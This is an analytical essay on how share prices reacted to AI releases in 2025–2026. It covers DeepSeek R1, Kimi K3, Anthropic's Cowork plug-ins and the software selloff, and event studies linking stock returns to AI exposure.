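Chip shares in the S&P 500 fell 4.3% on the Thursday, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026), a Reuters report that doesn't mention Kimi. Alphabet lost nearly 4.5% that day after reports that it had delayed its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026). That loss is about two-thirds of Alphabet's fall in Taboga's table. Nvidia lost 2.2% on the Friday (Choe, 2026, *The sell-off for AI stars worsens, while oil prices keep jumping*),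 so slightly more than half of its 4.6% fall came on the Thursday.

It isn't even clear whether K3 was out when the market fell on Thursday. Taboga and the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) date the release to Thursday, 16 July. TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026), a report on Friday's closing prices in Hong Kong, dates it to the 17th. Friday morning in Beijing is Thursday evening in New York, after the market has closed. If TechWeb is right, K3 can't explain any of Thursday's fall unless the news leaked.

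The evidence that K3 hurt Zhipu is better. TechWeb reports that Zhipu's shares fell 28.5% on Friday, so most of the 35.1% fall came on the day investors were certainly reacting to K3. The rest implies a fall of about 9% on Thursday. The shares had another reason to fall that week, because Zhipu had sold about HK$31.4 billion of new shares, as its law firm, Linklaters (2026), announced on 13 July. But the sale was only about 4% of the company's market value, and investors had known about it for days.

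Other explanations are easier to check against Friday's prices. Oil rose 4.6% on fears about shipping in the Persian Gulf, which would weigh on most shares, but shares in general fell far less than chip shares. Rising interest rates don't explain that day's fall, since the yield on ten-year American government bonds slipped from 4.57% to 4.55%, though releases of open-weight models may themselves move bonds. Choe adds that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors worried that they had risen too far. TNW's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* also treats K3 as one trigger among several. It includes in the selloff a fall of more than 6% in South Korea's main index, but Choe reports that the Korean market was closed that Friday for a holiday. A fall there earlier in the week is better evidence of chip shares' existing trouble than of K3's effect.

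Taboga also looked at pre-IPO futures, which let traders bet on a company's value before it lists its shares. Those on Anthropic fell 1.8% and those on OpenAI fell 5.0%. Taboga cautions against comparing them directly with ordinary shares because they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, often in small amounts and among an unusual group of investors. The market analyst Tony Sycamore said that K3 had reduced estimates of the two companies' combined value by $314 billion. For falls of 5% or less to produce that loss, the companies would have had to be worth more than $6 trillion together. Sycamore may have used different prices or a longer period, but the two sets of figures imply very different losses, which shows how uncertain such values are.

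### When prices move on old news

K3 hit share prices within about a day, while R1 took a week. If prices absorb public information quickly, the delay needs explaining.

A share price can move a long way on old news, as that of the biotechnology company EntreMed did in May 1998. On Sunday 3 May the *New York Times* ran an article about two of the company's drugs, which had made tumours in mice disappear. The shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they touched $85 and closed at $51.81, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*. EntreMed's finance chief said that the article had made more people aware of the research and that there were no new findings. *Nature* had published the results more than five months earlier, and newspapers, including the *New York Times*, had covered them then. The shares rose 28% to $15.25 on the day of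 the *Nature* paper, but lost nearly all of that gain by May. After the second article they stayed above $30 for at least three weeks.

A little algebra turns this into a test. Suppose a fact is worth V to a share and the price already includes a fraction q of it. Repeating the fact should then move the price by

(1 − q) × V

If investors all know the fact and believe it, q is 1 and repeating it doesn't move the price. EntreMed's shares stood at $11.91 before the *Nature* paper and $12.06 on the Friday before the article. If Monday's close was right and nothing else had affected the company in between, the research was worth about $40 a share, yet the price had risen by less than half of one per cent of that in five months. It's hard to believe biotechnology investors had overlooked a paper in *Nature* so completely. More likely, Friday's price, Monday's price or both were badly wrong.

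To apply this stale-news test, an analyst first identifies the exact fact that supposedly moved the price and the date it became public. The analyst then checks how the price moved on that date and what else investors learned just before the later move. If they learned nothing else, the later move probably happened because investors were paying more attention to the old fact.

For R1, the best-known fact was the $5.576 million training cost, which DeepSeek had published a month before Nvidia's fall, in a technical report on the base model dated 27 December 2024. R1 itself, with its low prices, came out on 20 January, when American markets were closed for a holiday. Investors then had four full trading days to react, and mostly didn't. Machine learning specialists took notice immediately, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), but public attention peaked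 a week later, when DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store. Fortune (2025) described interest in the model's low cost growing over the weekend before the fall. The timing of the fall therefore matches public attention much more closely than the release of the facts.

A defender of efficient markets can reasonably reply that investors needed time to verify what they had read. They had reason to doubt a startling cost figure from a little-known company. The figure also mattered less in December, before R1 showed that a reasoning model built on that cheap base could match o1. Because R1's weights were public, outsiders could spend the week running it to measure how much computing it needed to answer a question, which directly affects demand for chips.

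This reply probably explains part of the delay, but it doesn't fit the training cost well. The app's popularity gave investors some evidence of adoption, but not of what the model had cost to train. Investors waiting for verification of that cost didn't have it when shares fell on 27 January. The research firm SemiAnalysis published its doubts about DeepSeek's costs four days later, and a peer-reviewed account of R1's training didn't appear until September. K3 doesn't fit the reply well either. Moonshot planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so when Zhipu's shares fell, outsiders could use the model through Moonshot's service and read test results but could not yet run it themselves. After R1, however, investors knew what a strong Chinese release could do to share prices, and may have been watching for the next one.

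Attention probably determined which day Nvidia's shares fell, but old and important information may account for much of the size of the fall. A late reaction can still move a price closer to the right value. But anyone using the price to date advances in capability would have placed R1 a week late and the improvement in training efficiency a month late.

### What the recovery proves

Demand for chips did not fall after R1. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue was $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Its market value had been about $3.5 trillion before the January 2025 fall. By 24 April 2026 it was above $5 trillion, according to Weijin (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*.

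Use of AI models grew even faster. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) rose from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion, but their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter customers can switch models easily, so these developers probably lost more share there than elsewhere.

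Taboga calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use a resource more efficiently and end up consuming more of it. If a task needs a tenth of the computing, total demand for computing rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Use of AI did grow by far more than that, but R1 was only one cause. Models also began to use many more tokens per task, and companies kept increasing their spending on data centres.

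The later figures rule out the most extreme fear of January 2025, that cheap models would soon shrink the market for AI chips, but they don't prove that investors were wrong to sell. Suppose Nvidia's shares stood at $100 and investors learned of a 30% chance that cheaper training would halve the company's value. The right price would be 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $50 = $85. If the danger passed, the shares would return to $100, a gain of nearly 18%. This would happen seven times out of ten, even though the fall to $85 was exactly right.

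Nvidia's recovery also reflects everything else that happened to the company in the meantime. In late November 2026, after Jensen Huang had resigned and returned, Nvidia was worth roughly $4 trillion. The January sellers look less mistaken judged by that value than by April's, but neither value shows what Nvidia would have been worth if DeepSeek had never released R1.

If prices repeatedly fell after releases like this one and soon rebounded without fresh news, that would be better evidence of a mistake. Zhao looked for a reversal of the gains among companies likely to use AI and didn't find one. These companies continued to do better than the others for about a month after the event, which counts against the idea that the gains were only excitement.

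Investors also seem to have changed how they interpret cheap models. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, which by July cost $0.87 per million output tokens. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% on the day of the release, Weijin notes, though other news may have helped. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest early effects were on other Chinese companies' shares. Chinese companies' shares fell most after both V4 and K3, even though K3 was comparatively expensive. This supports Taboga's emphasis on competition among suppliers, but it suggests that K3's high price contributed less to Zhipu's fall than the comparison with R1 implies.

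## Judging the fall in software shares in early 2026

R1 and K3 were new models, and a selloff followed each. Most reports blame the software selloff of early 2026 on Anthropic's plug-ins for Claude Cowork. The plug-ins came without a new model, so it's less obvious what investors could have learned from them.

### What happened, and when

Software shares were falling before the plug-ins existed. On 29 January, CNBC's *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear* reported that a large fund of American software shares was about 22% below its recent high and had lost more than 13% that month. So it must have ended 2025 roughly 10% below that high, before Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January. The fund lost 5.4% on 29 January alone. Reuters' *US software stocks slump as AI disruption fears take over* (2026) reported that the German software maker SAP had given a disappointing cloud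 forecast, and that ServiceNow fell 11% even though its forecast beat expectations.

Anthropic released the plug-ins on Friday 30 January. Investors could trade on the news all Monday, but the big falls came on Tuesday 3 February. They began in London before American markets opened, as Easton, Ren and Reinicke noted in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*.

Reports differ on how far shares in the legal publisher Thomson Reuters fell that day. The best estimate of the closing loss is 16%, from Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*, which also gives 14% for RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, and 13% for the Dutch publisher Wolters Kluwer. Longport's *US stocks erupt in AI panic* gives 20.7% for Thomson Reuters, the low point during trading. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) gives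 nearly 18%, measured while the shares were still trading.

The $1 trillion loss often attributed to the plug-ins is misleading. Reuters journalists Singh and Ahmed counted it over seven trading days that began on 28 January, two days before the release. The index they used includes Microsoft, which lost $357 billion on 29 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). That is more than a third of the trillion dollars. Microsoft had just reported record AI spending and slower cloud growth, so its shareholders seem to have worried that AI would earn too little, not that it would replace software.

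Over the next three weeks the selling spread to other industries. Shares in insurance brokers fell after Insurify, an online insurance agent, launched a comparison app inside ChatGPT (Hughes, *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears*, 2026). Shares in wealth managers fell a day later, when the start-up Altruist added tax planning to its AI assistant (ThinkAdvisor, *Wealth Manager Stocks Sink as Altruist Releases AI Tax Tool*, 2026).

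IBM's shares had their steepest one-day fall since October 2000 on Monday 23 February. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) explains that Anthropic had published a blog post that day about using its programming tool, Claude Code, to modernise software written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still run on IBM machines. Several companies in the Citrini Research scenario, published the day before, also fell, according to CNN figures quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *Traders who have ignored threats to Fed independence, erratic trade policy* (2026).

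| Day of the fall | Losses | News that reports blamed | When the news came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | LegalZoom 19.7%, Thomson Reuters 16%, RELX 14% | Anthropic's plug-ins | 30 January |
| 9 February | Willis Towers Watson 12%, Arthur J. Gallagher 9.9%, Aon 9.3% | Insurify's app | 3 February |
| 10 February | Schwab, Raymond James and LPL, more than 7% each | Altruist's tax tool | 10 February |
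| 23 February | IBM 13.2% | Anthropic's COBOL post | 23 February |
| 23 February | KKR 8.9%, American Express 7.2%, DoorDash 6.6% | Citrini's scenario | 22 February |

### What the plug-ins contained

A Cowork plug-in is a folder of files. According to Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins*, it can bundle skills, connectors, slash commands and sub-agents. A skill is a text file of instructions for Claude on a particular task. Connectors link Claude to other programs, slash commands start set procedures, and sub-agents are additional instances of the model that do parts of the job. Anthropic published 11 plug-ins for work such as sales, finance, marketing and customer support.

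The legal plug-in reviews contracts, sorts incoming confidentiality agreements and drafts standard replies. The blogger xoself counted 2,791 lines of text in it. A lawyer at the firm Reed Smith said "None of this is groundbreaking" and described the plug-in as a set of good prompts and workflow maps on top of Claude's existing language model.

Cowork was also largely a repackaging of Claude Code. The programmer Simon Willison had been saying for some time that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a developer's tool, and that it mainly needed a friendlier interface. Willison (2026) wrote in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that Cowork provided one.

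Packaging can still change how many people use a technology. Jenn McCarron, a former head of legal operations at Netflix, told Bloomberg Law (*Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool*, 2026) that other vendors already sold automatic sorting of confidentiality agreements, but few of the largest American companies used it. A company that already pays for Claude could now try it at little extra cost. Sheena Ferrari, who has held similar jobs at Fitbit and Zendesk, was less impressed because she would have to hire someone to set up the plug-in. In the chain from capability to price, the plug-ins might have affected usefulness and adoption, but they did not change what the model could do.

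### Did investors learn what agents could do?

Investors might have learned something new even though the technology was old. Most of them don't write software, so few would have watched Claude Code work through a long task. Cowork and its plug-ins showed them an agent reading a contract or building a financial model. If that was their first good look at an ability programmers had known about for months, they had a sound reason to sell, though prices reacted late.

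AI capability did advance that week. On Thursday 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which could coordinate teams of agents and take in up to a million tokens of text at once. Anthropic said it was especially good at financial research. Nolan reported that shares in the financial data company FactSet fell 10%, and that S&P Global and Moody's also dropped sharply. This explanation predicts such falls, because these companies sell the kind of work the model had supposedly become better at.

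But FactSet had already fallen 10.5% on the Tuesday, when the only news from Anthropic was the plug-ins. Investors reacted about equally to a folder of instructions and to a better model, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to the size of the technical advance. (OpenAI also released a new coding model on the Thursday, which makes it harder to credit that day's losses to Anthropic alone.)

### A supplier becomes a competitor

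Start-ups such as Harvey and Legora had been selling AI tools to lawyers for more than two years, many built on models from Anthropic or OpenAI. With the legal plug-in, Anthropic began offering a product to the same customers, which Morningstar called the first direct push into legal technology by a major model developer. Investors could learn of Anthropic's move on 30 January without the model becoming any more capable, and the move explains why legal publishers led the fall.

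According to Morningstar, legal work brings in 45% of Thomson Reuters' operating profit but only 10% to 13% of RELX's and Wolters Kluwer's. If every dollar of profit is worth about the same to shareholders, and the legal business accounted for the whole fall in each company's shares, a 16% fall at Thomson Reuters would mean that its legal business had lost 36% of its value. RELX's 14% fall would mean that its legal business had lost more than all of its value, so investors must have marked down its other businesses too.

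Investors may have expected Anthropic to enter many more markets, since most of the plug-ins had nothing to do with law. Shares in London Stock Exchange Group fell 13% despite the company having no overlap with what Anthropic had released, according to interactive investor's *AI software sell-off*. The legal plug-in did no legal research, which Morningstar considers the core of what Thomson Reuters and RELX sell to lawyers. The more exposed part of Thomson Reuters was its workflow software, a smaller business that the company was counting on for growth.

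The rebound of 24 February supports the competition explanation. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* recounts that Anthropic announced plug-ins that day that connect to products from Salesforce, Intuit, FactSet and others instead of bypassing them, and that software shares jumped, though they stayed well below their earlier levels. The announcement gave investors who feared Anthropic as a rival good reason to be reassured, but it would hardly have reassured those who mainly feared what agents could do, because it meant that agents could now operate more programs. The evidence isn't conclusive, because shares often rebound after a day as bad as 23 February.

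### Fewer employees, fewer subscriptions

Software companies often charge for each person who uses a program. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, argued that AI threatens this model by letting customers do more with fewer staff. A software company's revenue can then fall even if it keeps all its customers.

Profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue because many costs are fixed. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $75 million, so its profit is $25 million. Its customers cut the number of users by 10%, and revenue falls to $90 million. If the company can save only $2 million in costs, its profit falls to $17 million, a drop of 32%.

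This is probably the best explanation for ServiceNow's fall in January. Good results for the coming year don't help much if shareholders are worried about how many office workers there will be in 2032. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs similarly said that near-term earnings would often be insufficient to disprove the long-term risk. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the worry was mistaken.

Software companies may also have been more vulnerable than their growth suggested. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* cites an analysis of a forecast that software spending would grow 14.7% in 2026. About nine percentage points of that growth would come from higher prices for existing software. Growth that relies on price rises is hard to sustain if customers gain a cheaper alternative.

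Per-user pricing can't explain the whole episode, though. Insurance brokers mostly earn commissions, and wealth managers usually charge a percentage of the money they manage. The argument was also no stronger on 3 February than on the day before. Comparing software companies that charge per user with those that charge by usage would test the argument much better than the sector's average fall does.

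### A frightening story in a falling market

By early February many investors were selling software shares for reasons that had little to do with the latest product. Singh and Ahmed reported that bets against software shares had been rising for three months, hedge funds had cut their holdings, and investors who had borrowed to trade were having to sell quickly. Few bargain hunters stepped in. Shares in Blue Owl, an asset manager that lends to software companies, fell for the ninth day running on 3 February, so their decline began on 22 January, more than a week before the plug-ins came out. In that market, almost any AI announcement might have set off more selling.

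Some of the announcements were very minor. Insurify's app helped consumers compare car insurance, whereas brokers such as Aon mainly serve businesses. Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026) dates the news of the app to 3 February, six days before the brokers' shares fell, so the announcement also does badly on the stale-news test. Insurify's co-founder, Giorgos Zacharia, told S&P Global that the fall was possibly an "overreaction". He had an incentive to promote the app, so his remark is more credible than the same remark from a broker.

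Altruist's tax tool was not very new either. Digital Wealth News' *Advisor Tech Talk (Week of 2/17/26)* (2026) pointed out that other products had offered advisers similar results for years. Citizens analyst Devin Ryan saw little fundamentally new, "just the market fragility on the topic", according to Tiger Brokers' *Wealth Management Stocks Take a Hit. Blame AI*. Security software shares also fell after Anthropic launched a tool on 20 February that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, although Google and OpenAI had similar ones.

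In these episodes, shares fell 7% to 12% after products with little new in them, so a 16% fall at Thomson Reuters is weak evidence that Anthropic's plug-ins contained a breakthrough. Falls of this kind were quite probable in February 2026 whether or not agents had just improved, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Citrini's "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" was a scenario, not a product announcement. It imagined AI agents replacing so many office workers by June 2028 that consumer spending collapsed. It probably moved some prices, since it gave investors a reason to sell DoorDash, a food delivery company, and Anthropic's post about COBOL did not. How much it moved them is less certain. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) notes that uncertainty over trade policy also pushed shares down that day. News reports tend to list the companies that fell most, so a fair test would compare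 the abnormal return of every company in the scenario with those of similar companies it left out.

The falling market and the frightening story were not really separate, which weakens this explanation. Investors sold software in January partly because they were already worried about AI, though they also had some ordinary reasons. Easton and colleagues report that only 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue expectations that earnings season, compared with 85% of technology companies overall. A mere scare should also fade quickly, but Arthur J. Gallagher's shares, down 9.9% on the Monday, were down 17.9% by the Thursday.

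### An event study of Anthropic's announcements

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) tested whether announcements about modernising old software hit some companies harder than others. The sample has 31 companies in three groups. Eight, including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, sell services for older systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may still depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, whose average return Gong used in place of the market's.

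The clearest result is for 24 February. The service companies lost an average of 6.39% relative to the benchmark from the day before to the day after, with a standard error of 1.40 points. The financial companies lost 2.61%. Gong also reports a shorter window that leaves out the day before, and subtracting one from the other shows when the losses came:

| Group | 23 to 25 February | 24 and 25 February | 23 February alone |
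|---|---|---|---|
| Service companies | −6.39% | −0.92% | −5.47% |
| Financial companies | −2.61% | +0.26% | −2.87% |

Nearly all of the fall happened on 23 February, when IBM plunged and shares traded for the first time since Citrini's scenario appeared. The other seven service companies contributed too. Even if IBM's entire 13.2% loss was abnormal, they must have lost an average of about 4.4% that day. So investors seem to have singled out companies that charge for work on old systems, as they should if they believed Anthropic's post. But Citrini's scenario, which was about the loss of office jobs, could have frightened shareholders in outsourcing companies just as much.

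The COBOL explanation fits the fall in the financial companies' shares less well, because cheaper modernisation should help a bank that runs on old software. American Express, one of the sixteen, appears in Citrini's scenario, and a collapse in consumer spending would hurt lenders in general.

Gong's benchmark is also a problem because it includes Salesforce, ServiceNow and Intuit, which the same fears had been hurting for weeks. The study therefore measures only how much worse the other groups did. When Salesforce and Intuit rose on news of their work with Anthropic on 24 February, the service companies looked worse by comparison even if nothing had happened to them.

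The statistical evidence is also thin. Gong scored each company by how often terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe" appeared in its official filings. The score did not clearly predict losses (its t-statistic was −0.95). Being a service company was associated with an extra loss of 2.6 percentage points, but the t-statistic of −1.95 fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. That calculation treats the 31 companies as independent, which they aren't. Gong chose to focus on 24 February partly because that date separated the groups most strongly, which makes an impressive result more likely by chance. The service companies' shares hardly moved around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on jobs.

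Gong presents all this as an exploratory illustration, which seems right. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) is a larger study, but the 29 events it pools are frontier model releases rather than plug-ins or blog posts.

### After February

Thomson Reuters' shares recovered from the plug-in fall within five weeks, but the recovery didn't last. Before the fall, they closed at $109.03 on 2 February, according to RTTNews' *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide 18%*, and by 9 March they were at $111.52, MarketBeat data show. At the end of July they fell 7% in a day to close at $98.83, Weiss Ratings' *Thomson Reuters Corporation (TRI) Down 7.1%* reported. That was 9% below the 2 February close.

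The shares stood at $207.67 on 1 August 2025, and about nine-tenths of their dollar loss over the following year came before the fall of 3 February 2026. Investors had worried since the summer of 2025 that AI would disrupt legal publishing, and those months of worry lowered the price much more than the plug-ins did.

Share prices can't show whether customers left. Thomson Reuters' results of 5 February were roughly in line with forecasts, but they covered the end of 2025. Business customers often sign for a year or more, so any damage would appear gradually as contracts came up for renewal. If Anthropic was taking customers, legal publishers should lose whole contracts, whereas if customers needed fewer staff, they should renew for fewer users. Margins could also shrink while revenue held up, because companies may cut prices or spend more on their own AI to keep customers.

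Anthropic went further into the legal market in May, when it released 12 more legal plug-ins and more than 20 connectors to software that lawyers already use. In the announcement, *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), it also said that legal professionals had become Cowork's most engaged users among knowledge workers. Investors who sold in February because they expected Anthropic to compete for lawyers' business were right about its plans, whatever the effect on Thomson Reuters' sales.

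The price evidence suggests that software shares fell in early February because nervous investors were already selling them when a major AI developer began competing for software companies' customers. The nervousness explains the timing and the spread to insurers and wealth managers, while the new competition explains the legal publishers' losses and perhaps the rebound of 24 February. Worries about per-user pricing probably matter more for the slow decline of software shares than for any single day. A sudden gain in capability is the least supported explanation, although investors would hardly have been so frightened if agents had not already become useful.

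## Pooling many model releases: what stock returns show

The software selloff had several plausible causes, which can't be separated by studying a single episode. Averaging over many model releases helps because the other news is different each time. An interest-rate scare may push some shares down during one release, and good earnings may push them up during the next. Over enough releases, such effects roughly cancel, leaving whatever effect the releases have in common.

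Averaging stock returns across model releases works only if other news is unrelated to the timing of the releases and the releases push the same companies' stocks in the same direction. DeepSeek R1 hurt chipmakers' stocks, but a model that needs more computing might help them, and the two returns could average close to zero even if investors reacted strongly to both.

Expectations also complicate the average. Prices move when a release is better or worse than investors expected, and investors who forecast well should be pleasantly surprised about as much as they are disappointed. Over a long period, the average reaction to releases should be close to zero however fast the models improve, so an average well above zero needs explaining.

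### Exposure through a company's jobs

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied only one release, that of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but pooled many companies. They had ChatGPT judge how much a language model could help with each of 19,265 work tasks. According to a summary of the research by the investment firm Mirova, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, 14% of the tasks were directly exposed, meaning that the model could speed them up by itself. Another 22% were indirectly exposed, because they would also need software built around the model.

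An occupation's exposure score depends on how many of its tasks are exposed, and a company's score depends on which occupations its employees have. If half of a company's staff have jobs that score 50% and the other half have jobs that score 10%, the company scores 30%. The average across 2,518 companies was 35.4%.

The researchers then formed a portfolio that buys shares in the most exposed companies and bets against the least exposed, so its return is the difference between the two groups' returns. It gained about 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release, or 0.45% a day. Part of that gain could come from known patterns in share returns, such as small companies' shares tending to move together. Adjusting for five such patterns lowers the gain to 0.35% a day, or a little under 4% over the two weeks.

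The scores cover the work a company's employees do, not the products it sells. At a company like Chegg, staff might work faster with AI even as AI replaces the company's product. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that workforce exposure had a separate effect from product exposure. Investors seem to have expected savings on labour. Dessaint (2025) pointed out in *Discussion of “Generative AI and Firm Values”* that analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies but not their sales forecasts. Companies one standard deviation more exposed also posted 8% fewer jobs after the release, though many technology companies were cutting back in 2023 for other reasons.

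Studying many companies doesn't rule out confounding news, because the same news can affect all of them. On the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, signalled that interest rates would soon rise more slowly, and American shares jumped. Companies with many office workers probably include many whose profits lie far in the future, and lower rates help such companies most. The five-pattern adjustment should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all. OpenAI had also been selling access to similar models for months, so investors may have learned more from the release about how popular a chatbot could be than about what language models could do.

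This study's measure of AI capability comes from ChatGPT's judgments about tasks, made before any share prices are examined. If those judgments are wrong, the ranking of companies is wrong too. In a 2026 talk for the Atlanta Fed, Schubert distinguished theoretical exposure, which is all the scores measure, from actual adoption and from the economic value that adoption brings.

### Exposure through share prices

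In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, the economists Nicola Borri, Yukun Liu and Aleh Tsyvinski used share prices to determine which companies were exposed. They had records of 380 trillion tokens of paid model use on OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. They combined weekly growth in tokens, dollars spent and active users into a single number, the AI factor, which is high in weeks when use grew unusually fast. For each company they then fitted this equation to the previous 13 weeks of returns:

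R = a + b·Rₘ + c·AI

R and Rₘ are the weekly returns of the share and the market relative to a safe investment, and AI is the AI factor. The coefficient c, the company's AI beta, measures how strongly the share moves with AI use after allowing for the market.

Each week they sorted companies into fifths by AI beta and recorded the next week's returns. From March 2024 to March 2026, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by an average of 60.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a week, with a t-statistic of 2.85. These averages give large companies more weight. With equal weights, the gap is 29.3 basis points and the t-statistic is 1.89, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

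Thirteen weeks is very little data for estimating three numbers, and some of the ranks are odd. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, has the highest average AI beta in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices has one of the lowest. But random errors in the betas would normally shrink the gap between the fifths rather than create one, so the gap is more credible than any one company's rank.

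AI betas can also change quickly. Over the whole sample, software companies' shares showed no clear relation to the AI factor, but in the sample's last quarter, in early 2026, they returned about 1% more in a week when the factor was one standard deviation higher. The simplest account of the software selloff is that investors treated every increase in AI use as bad news for software, which should have made the relation negative. The result fits poorly with that account, though a dozen or so weeks of data can't settle the question.

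### What happened around releases

Borri and colleagues also compared the returns of companies with high and low AI betas around 29 releases by five "frontier" developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 releases by others. The table gives the average gap in returns from the release day to five trading days later, with t-statistics in brackets. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well.

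| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% (3.31) | 1.0% (2.60) |
| Market movement | 1.2% (2.12) | 0.7% (1.75) |
| Five patterns and momentum | 0.9% (1.80) | 0.3% (0.72) |

High-beta companies also outperformed in weeks without a frontier release, by an average of 34.3 basis points (t = 2.15). At that rate, the gap would be about 0.4% over six trading days, so roughly a quarter of the unadjusted 1.7% would probably have appeared without a release.

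The weaker response to other developers' releases is suggestive at best. If the two groups are independent, the standard errors implied by the table give a t-statistic for the difference of about 1.2 before adjustment and 1.1 after it. The releases are also grouped by developer rather than by model quality, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, counts as a frontier release, while xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 do not. Even a real difference could therefore reflect how closely investors follow Google and OpenAI.

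The 29 windows aren't fully independent either. OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4.5 three days after Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025, so its window includes the following Wednesday, when the S&P 500 rose 9.5% after President Trump paused most of his new tariffs. A move that large can noticeably affect an average of 29 windows, and adjusting for the market removes only part of the effect.

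The researchers were right to date R1, an important case, to its release rather than to the fall in Nvidia's shares a week later. They also found that the gap began to open before frontier releases. This could reflect leaks and well-founded rumours, or developers choosing to release models when AI shares were already rising.

### Risk, surprises or luck

Investors may demand a higher return for holding shares that would fall if AI disappointed. High-beta companies would then earn more on average even if AI progressed as expected, so the gap would not be evidence about capability. This would also explain gains in weeks without releases. But theory doesn't clearly predict a higher return, because workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might buy shares that rise with AI use as insurance and accept a lower return on them.

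The gap is also so large that risk is unlikely to explain all of it. It averages 60.4 basis points a week, or about 31% a year before compounding. The t-statistic implies that the average annual return was about twice its yearly volatility, while the ratio for the American stock market has historically been closer to 0.4. If investors had expected a return this high for the risk, they would have bought high-beta shares until the gap shrank.

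A run of good surprises explains the size more easily. If about a quarter of the weeks contained a frontier release, the two averages imply a gap of roughly 1.4% in those weeks, and more than half of the total gain would have come from them. AI use and company profits could also have beaten expectations in other weeks. Of the three explanations, only this one would make the gap evidence about AI progress, and then only about progress relative to expectations, which nobody measured separately.

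The gap could still be due to luck. Borri and colleagues repeatedly resampled blocks of weeks from their data and got a plausible range of 24.1 to 96.6 basis points, well above zero. But resampling only reuses weeks that happened, and nearly all of these fell within one AI boom. A crash in AI shares would test the result much better. The gap was also statistically insignificant in emerging markets and in China, where investors follow AI closely and the estimate was negative. The researchers suggest this is because Chinese companies are further from the frontier of AI development, but a weak or accidental pattern would produce the same result.

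### What the use of models measures

People may use more tokens because models can do more, because prices have fallen, or because AI is fashionable. The average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token fell by about half over the period. Weekly use on the site grew more than a thousandfold, and some of that growth must have come from people switching from other services.

According to *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), American spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. Neither spending nor token counts are a substitute for measuring the quality of the models.

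Public interest in AI, at least as measured by Google searches for artificial intelligence, doesn't explain the results. Searches account for only 2.7% of the weekly variation in the AI factor, and controlling for them raises the gap between the top and bottom fifths to 69.1 basis points. After controlling for chip stocks' returns, the gap is 35.0 basis points and only marginally significant.

Some evidence favours capability as the explanation. The gap was 51.6 basis points when the researchers measured exposure using only closed models, whose weights developers keep private and which include most of the leading models, and 23.0 when they used open-weight models. It was also larger for long prompts, which tend to accompany harder work, than for short ones. But exposure to growth in agentic use, where a model calls outside tools, gave a gap of only 2.4 basis points. A gap driven by capability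 should probably have appeared there too, since agentic use made up more than half of all tokens by the end of the period and was where capability was advancing most visibly. The estimate doesn't rule out a large effect, though, because it is very imprecise and the record of agentic use is short.

### Two rankings that disagree

Both methods rank companies by exposure to AI, but they measure different kinds of exposure. A task score predicts where a language model could help with the work, while an AI beta captures anything that makes a share rise and fall with AI use. Borri and colleagues converted their betas into scores for occupations and compared them with several task-based measures, including the one from Eisfeldt and colleagues. The correlations were all below 0.08 in absolute value. A list of "AI-exposed companies" therefore depends heavily on the method used to make it, and task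 scores are the better guide to which workforces could change.

Neither ranking measures the size of an advance, because a gap like the 1.7% around frontier releases also depends on what investors expected and who captures the value.

### From returns to a productivity gain

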